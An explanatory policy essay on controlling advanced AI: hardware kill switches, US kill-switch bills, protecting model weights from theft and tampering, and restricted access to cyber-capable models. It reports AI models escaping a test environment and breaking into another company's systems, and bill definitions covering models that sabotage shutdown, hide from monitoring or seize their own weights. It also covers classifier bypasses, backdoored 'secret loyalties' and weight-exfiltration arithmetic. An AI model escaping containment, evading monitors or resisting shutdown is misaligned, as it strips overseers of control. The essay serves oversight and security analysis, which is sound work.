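China objects to a switch in an American chip because Americans would control it. Some researchers have proposed chips that enforce rules no single government can change. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues described one such design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A second processor monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or halt one that did not, without revealing the model or the data. The design would be public. The parties to an agreement could update the rules, and an update could require digital signatures from several of them.

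The number of signatures required determines how many key holders it takes to misuse the system and how many it takes to block it. Suppose five states each hold one key. If an order needs three signatures, any three states can abuse the power, and any three can prevent its use by refusing to sign. If an order needs all five, abuse requires every state to collude, but any one state can block an order in an emergency.

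A chip's behaviour when it receives no order also matters. If a chip runs until it gets a signed stop command, its owner can escape control by disconnecting it. Making the chip run only while it has a current licence prevents this, but any group of states that can block a renewal can then shut the chip down by not signing. Under a five-signature rule, any one of the five states could do this alone.

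The states would still have to trust the factory, because a manufacturer could add an extra key that is not in the public design. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, but they would be much more likely to catch a change made to every chip than one made only to the few that a particular customer receives. Spot checks on a training run have a similar limitation.

### Two bills on stopping AI systems

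In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Days later, on 23 July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill concerns models that companies run as a service, not chips.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out its terms. The bill would apply to models whose development took computing worth more than $100 million, if the company offers the model to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to be able to

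- stop the model from processing new requests,
- restrict users' access and block suspicious accounts,
- reduce the model's computing power,
- disable individual capabilities, and
- shut the model down completely.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no deaths or damage. They include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

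The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out. Homeland Security would not get direct access to the company's servers, but officials could inspect them afterwards. The company would also have to preserve the weights so it could restart the model later. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

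Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government probably could not use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His first objection is strong if officials have to detect the incident, consult two other departments and write an order before anyone acts. It is weaker against the duty to build the controls, because the company could use them on its own initiative within minutes.

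The bill would do little about copies of a model on other people's machines. A developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. If the duty extended to models that customers run on their own networks, it could create a security problem for those customers. Under such a duty, Anthropic would have had to build into Claude Gov the remote control that the Pentagon had wrongly accused the company of having.

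The bill also offers little protection against a backdoor planted by a developer's own leaders. A secret loyalty that a rogue employee trained into a model might count as a goal the developer never intended, but one that the chief executive ordered would not. The people who would have to carry out a shutdown order would also report to the chief executive.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Kennedy intends the switch for a model that has escaped effective human control, for example by improving itself.

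On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so open-ended it could cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Neither bill appears to have advanced since, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

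### The Clipper chip

Reber's statement on the H20 compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, the US government's best-known attempt to build official access into hardware. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls so that only officials with legal authority could listen in. The system, known as key escrow, worked in four steps.

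1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split the key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither part was of any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then sent a block of 128 bits, which contained the temporary key in encrypted form, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
3. Investigators with legal authority recorded the call and used a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number. They then asked both offices for their parts of that chip's permanent key.
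4. They combined the parts, decrypted the temporary key and used it to decrypt the call.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was correct. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that this safeguard was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. This took an average of 42 minutes on the prototype device Blaze tested. The message was still just as well encrypted, but the block contained no key the police could use. The wait made the method impractical for phone calls, but people could still use it to send files.

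The flaw Blaze discovered in Clipper let users lock the police out, but it did not let strangers in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses Clipper as an argument against chip tracking, and wrongly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The flaw is better evidence that people can evade an official control than that outsiders can take it over. This is still relevant to the Chip Security Act, because smugglers have a strong incentive to evade tracking.

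Clipper failed mainly because few people wanted it. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts could not examine it properly. Foreign customers had no reason to buy phones whose keys the US government held, and anyone could get free encryption software without escrow. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center, and by 1996 the project was effectively over. An export rule would depend less on buyers' goodwill because Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives than telephone users had, although customers in China have more options because Huawei sells competing chips there.

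### Can someone else take over the switch?

Reber's objection to kill switches applies more generally, because a control built for one authority can be used by another. In 2004 and 2005, for example, unknown intruders tapped the phones of more than 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, through a function that the manufacturer Ericsson had built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges for lawful police wiretaps. The function was a known feature of the product, but that did not prevent its misuse. Vodafone had not installed the software that normally manages such taps and keeps records of them, which made the intrusion harder to notice.

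Another case involved Dual EC, the random-number generator with a possible secret key. Juniper Networks used it in its firewalls with its own point instead of the official one. In 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's point with another, so that whoever had chosen the new point could decrypt customers' traffic. They had to change only that constant, because the rest of the mechanism was already in the product. Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015.

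Supporters of a disclosed and audited switch can reply that having no official switch may be worse. If nobody can stop a dangerous system, one failure could do enormous harm, and governments without an official switch might try to obtain a secret one. Disclosure also lets outsiders test the mechanism, as Blaze did, and an audit can reveal who used it. The Greek case suggests that auditing matters more than disclosure.

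This reply is convincing for AI models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can already switch them off, so an intruder who took control of its systems could too. The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly add a legal power, which officials are the most likely to misuse. The phrase "a goal its developer never intended" could describe almost any embarrassing behaviour, and a government that disliked a chatbot's politics might use it as a pretext. The proportionality requirement limits this risk, and so does the company's role in carrying out the order, since officials could hardly shut down a widely used model in secret.

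The reply is much weaker for a kill switch in chips. Today the owner of a data centre can turn its chips off, but a foreign government generally can't. A kill switch would make it possible for a foreign government to turn off hundreds of thousands of machines, and someone with a stolen key could disable all of them at once. If the switch had a hardware flaw, the manufacturer might not be able to repair chips it had already sold. Tracking is less risky because someone who took over a system that only reads data would learn where the chips are but could not stop them.

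Disclosure also does little to reassure a customer who distrusts the supplier. An audit can confirm that a published switch works as described but can't rule out a second, hidden one. The Chinese regulator treated a public proposal in Congress as a reason to suspect that a chip already on sale contained a hidden control, and Nvidia had no way to prove that it didn't.

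## Protecting model weights from thieves and insiders

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, producing a thousand tokens with a trained model cost less than half a cent.

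When they wrote the report, Sella Nevo and colleagues knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, since both developers had already given the weights to outsiders.

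### Five classes of attacker and 38 routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It defined five classes of attacker and, for each class, a security level that sets out the protection a developer needs to stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection | Independent layers of security |
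|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic access rules | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Approval by several people, software that hinders copying | 2 |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
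| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights. Some are purely digital, such as exploiting a software flaw, cracking a password or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, tapping a cable or breaking into a building. Attackers have already used most of them against real organisations. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

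The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company. They judged eight routes infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states. A strong defence against one route does not make up for a weak defence against another, so a developer that fixes every software flaw can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

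### What the fifth level would take

At level 5, the developer would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Even authorised staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room, and nobody could work there unsupervised. The developer would make its own software and hardware or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. An engineer could not connect an outside device to repair an urgent fault, even if customers lost service as a result.

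RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The main difficulty is isolating the weights while customers use the model online. RAND recommends developing hardware that would let the model answer requests without releasing the weights. It would be similar to the sealed devices that banks use to protect encryption keys.

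Some of the experts thought the level 3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Publicly known attacks can't settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, but it warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

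Work on level 5 has started since then. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard meant to secure AI data centres without slowing research more than necessary. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country could reach level 5 if doing so became strategically important.

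In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By 19 October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had postponed the corresponding physical security in favour of other work.

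### Which attackers developers leave out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is unusually clear about which attackers the company was and was not planning for. Anthropic adopted these protections, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The protections are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks and "basic insiders". They are not designed to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

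Anthropic defines these two kinds of insider by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer with no hacking skill therefore counts as sophisticated if his job gives him access to those systems, and the standard does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

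This exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 later that month, described the change as a minor revision. That seems an understatement, because the standard no longer covered threats from a whole group of employees, whether or not a state had recruited them.

Anthropic says it excludes the most capable attackers because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists may learn little from Claude. But a thief or an employee with a grudge could sell or publish the weights, which would give the model to the less skilled people ASL-3 is supposed to keep from misusing it.

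Anthropic still requires these insiders to get a second person's approval for access to the weights. The exclusion means that Anthropic did not claim its controls were strong enough to stop them. In its announcement, Anthropic listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among the improvements still to come.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reorganised the company's commitments around a public roadmap and regular risk reports. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3 but says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI models. This monitoring would cover employees with access to the weights, but it may reveal a theft only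 after it has happened.

OpenAI has said less about weight theft. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption of weights, restricted networks and more monitoring for its model Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that a single compromised workload should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, and reported that the company was cutting back permissions that stay active when unused.

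On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious users could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. It does not list theft of the weights. None of the three announcements specifies which attackers the weight protections should stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI plans for an engineer who already has access. Many of OpenAI's controls would still hinder a thief, because isolation makes it harder for anyone to move data out.

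Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels. Its February 2025 version recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, level 3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate it. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, so the framework recommends protection against them only for models that call for level 3 or 4. These recommendations do not mean that Google has reached those levels.

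*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack commentary, estimates that the leading developers are at roughly RAND's level 3. The estimate isn't based on an audit, and it seems too high for protection against insiders. RAND's level 3 covers threats from disgruntled employees, whereas ASL-3 excludes those who can get access to the weights.

AI may also make RAND's classes out of date. In 2024, RAND associated large stocks of unknown software flaws with states. OpenAI reports that Astra has since found such flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A criminal group with a similar model might use attack routes that RAND's experts thought were open only to states. Stealing the weights of one such model could therefore help an attacker steal the weights of others.

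### Fewer copies and encryption in use

A developer can start by reducing the number of copies of the weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. At level 2, RAND recommends keeping weights on a limited number of monitored servers and never on employees' own devices. But researchers sometimes still store weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

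At level 3, staff work with the weights only through software that hinders copying. A researcher can run an experiment on the model without opening the weights file. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the number of people with access must also fall to the low tens. The software makes this choice easier, because more people can use the weights without being able to take them.

Encrypting model weights in storage or in transit between data centres is routine. Protecting them while the model runs is harder, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them first, and an administrator who controls the machine could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. The chip first proves which software it is running, and it receives the decryption key only if the weights' owner has approved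 that software.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It makes the developer depend on the chip's manufacturer, and attackers may still learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a possible research project, but in April the company chose two other projects. In its announcement about encryption for Astra, OpenAI does not specify whether the encryption covers weights in use.

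### Slowing the weights on their way out

The weights of a leading model are so large that a developer can try to make stealing them very slow by limiting how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold them. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind with ASL-3, and unusual traffic can trigger a block.

If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief copying them at 100 megabits a second needs about 44 hours, so he could start on a Friday evening and finish before work on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, the theft takes about 185 days.

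The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Cutting this to 4 makes the file a quarter of the size, so the transfer takes 46 days instead of 185, and the model usually loses only some of its quality. If the thief also controls ten separate exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes less than five days. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed copy, so a thief may well accept the loss of quality.

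The developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. A token of plain text takes up about 32 bits, so if a million customers each receive 50 tokens a second, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits a second. At that rate, an intruder could send out the weights, disguised as answers, in under three hours. Separate limits for each group of machines work better. A group that serves 1,000 customers needs only 1.6 megabits a second, and stealing the weights at that rate would take almost four months. An intruder who controlled many groups could still steal them faster by taking a different part from each.

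RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. At level 4, RAND recommends building them into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could lift a limit set there.

Even a delay of 185 days stops the theft only if someone notices it in that time, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Delay can also make the stolen model less useful to the thief, since the developer may have released a better one by the time the theft is finished. An insider who can connect a hard drive to the right machine avoids the network limit.

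Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of this knowledge can be shared in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen. A rival who obtained it would still need the chips and data to train a model.

### Requiring several people to approve

Anthropic's two-party control requires any employee who needs access to the weights to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

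A stricter rule might require three out of five key holders to approve. Suppose each has a 5% chance of coming under an attacker's control through bribery, blackmail or hacking, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the attacker controls at least three is

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. If any two of the five could approve access, the probability would be about 2.3%, and if any one could act alone, it would be about 23%.

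The risk also grows with the size of the group. If any two people out of 20 can approve access, an attacker has about a 26% chance of controlling at least two of them. This supports the experts who wanted RAND to recommend sharply reducing the number of people with access.

The calculation holds only if the chances are independent. If all five people use the same type of laptop, one flaw in it could compromise them all at once. If they all report to an executive who can order them to approve, and that executive also has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, the total risk rises from 0.12% to about 5%. Someone who receives many routine requests may also approve them without reading them.

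Some people may also be able to get around the approval rule, such as an administrator who can change the approval software or an employee of the cloud company that runs the machines. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but it has to rely on the partners to enforce them.

Investigators also need a record that an insider cannot rewrite without detection. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. At level 4, RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware. Tamper-evident logs make a theft harder to hide but do not prevent it, and they contain only the actions that the software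 records.

### Theft and tampering

RAND's levels cover only theft, which gives someone else a copy of the model but leaves the developer's copy unchanged. Tampering requires no theft and changes the model that the developer and its customers run, so it is the more direct way to plant a backdoor in a system that other people rely on. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts both the theft and the deliberate, malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents. Nevo's proposed national programme also covers both.

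Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing against tampering, because the attacker sends data in and may not need to send much. A 2-terabyte model holds a trillion weights at two bytes each. Changing one weight in a million means sending a million new values and their positions, about 7 megabytes, which takes about a minute at 1 megabit per second. A working backdoor might require a larger edit, but probably not one that takes months to send. Multi-party approval can protect against both theft and tampering if it is required for changing the weights as well as reading them.

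A developer that has signed its weights still has to check that its machines are running the signed file. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a project to do this. The company was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to sabotage its work or make the model serve their own goals. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one harmless fault. Like a signature, these checks would not reveal a backdoor planted before the weights were approved.

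A developer gains more from discovering tampering than from discovering theft. It can undo tampering by restoring an earlier version of the weights, provided it kept one and knows that version predates the change. If someone stole the weights, the developer can close the route the thief used but can't get the copy back.

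## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: full abilities for selected users

A developer that protects its weights from theft must still decide who may use the model, and for what. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the operating system OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

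The abilities that help people repair software also help them attack it, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The company's programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore could not check how well they fit that description.

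### One model under two names

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for potentially harmful cyber work. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

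The classifiers are separate from the weights, so Anthropic can change what a particular customer may do without retraining the model. Engineers could also switch customers between models secretly, but Anthropic publicly describes the switch from Fable to Opus and tells the user when it happens.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

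Anthropic then tested eight other models, including one of its smaller ones, and all of them could write the same exploit. It also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government allowed a set of US organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

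### Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for everyday defence and Red for work such as authorised penetration tests.

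A model may fail to carry out a request because an outside filter blocks it or because the model itself was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares these two causes in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using advanced requests such as getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removed them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference to these requests, although it may matter more for routine defensive work. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

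Users with only Daybreak Blue get the same safeguards on Astra as the public. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses fewer requests only if the user's organisation is approved for Daybreak Red. Fewer users still can use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a further approval.

### Rules for choosing users

In October, Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos through its three-tier Cyber Verification Program. The table compares Anthropic's rules with OpenAI's as of around the start of December 2026.

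| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with rare exceptions |
| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on the Specialized tier | OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence | General factors |
| Records | Prompts and answers kept for 30 days by default, with some exemptions | Monitoring, with no stated period |
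| Withdrawal | At Anthropic's discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | No stated procedure |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | No stated procedure |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is fairly specific about what applicants must submit. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller company without either can submit other evidence, including certificates for at least two testers and a recent client reference. The Red Team tier allows up to 75 users per organisation and the Specialized tier up to 25, and both require background checks.

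An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious if the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review every new applicant for the Specialized tier, and its defence department was fighting Anthropic in court over Claude Gov at the time. Existing Glasswing members, whom Anthropic chose before it published these criteria, move into the tier without a new review for current models.

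OpenAI's criteria are much vaguer. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can easily claim to meet the last criterion, but an independent researcher may struggle to know what would be enough. OpenAI does say a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access.

Neither company's published rules let rejected applicants appeal to anyone outside the company. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply with better evidence, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

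### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release (summarised in Fortune, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg published.

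Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But if Bloomberg's account is right, checking the partner organisations did not keep the group out, because it got in through a contractor. The security rules Anthropic has since introduced, such as short-lived passwords and company-controlled devices, would make it harder to get in through a customer, but they do not cover Anthropic's own suppliers.

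### Staff, cloud hosts and government testers

A developer's own staff can use a model before customers do, and without the same restrictions. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design roughly tenfold. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control of the machine.

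Until the software's makers fix such flaws, the AI developer knows hundreds of ways to attack other people's computers. OpenAI says it is working with partners and open-source developers to fix them. In April, Anthropic published hashes of its reports on unfixed flaws, so it cannot change the reports later without detection. The hashes do not show whether someone at the company used a flaw in the meantime.

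Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding members of Glasswing, and they also host Mythos for other customers. Their systems affect how well Anthropic can monitor those customers. On one Google service, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let people review the warnings from automated monitoring, so Anthropic admits only certain customers there.

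Government testers are another group with special access. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them.

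### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access: outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. Apollo Research tests AI models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator.

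Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

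Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Accenture, a consulting company, does not meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

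OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and relevant training data. Apollo is not allowed to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose the refusal.

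These terms matter more because of a dispute in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, staff may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

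Apollo's access to training data and records of changes made during training is close to what an auditor needs when looking for a planted backdoor. But its assignment is only to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. This wording, like that of the AI Kill Switch Act, leaves out a secret loyalty that the developer's own leaders ordered.

### A head start for defenders, or for chosen companies

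The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. By then, Glasswing's first partners had found, though not necessarily fixed, more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws, so a longer head start helps only if that work speeds up.

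Restricting access also makes misuse harder. A criminal who wants to use Mythos has to pass an identity check, leave records and risk losing access. These obstacles would probably stop many casual attackers, but they would be much less effective against someone who took over an approved user's account, or against an approved organisation that used the model for its own attacks.

Critics object that two companies now decide who gets an advantage over competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the first day, while smaller rivals apparently had to wait until October for an open application process. Axios adds that selective access lets both developers earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell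 to everyone. OpenAI says it also allows approved partners to build its cyber models into their own products, so those partners can sell something that unapproved competitors cannot.

Governments have gained an advantage too. A foreign company that tests the security of power grids needs a review involving the US government before it can join Anthropic's highest tier. The June order also showed how quickly companies can lose access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration among security companies that had lost access.

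The developers can reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. OpenAI argues that defenders everywhere need these models before attackers have them, and Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Access has become easier in practice, and small security firms, not just famous companies, can now use the newest Mythos model for defence. Even Anthropic's Defense tier includes it, and the company aims to answer applications for that tier within two days. *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

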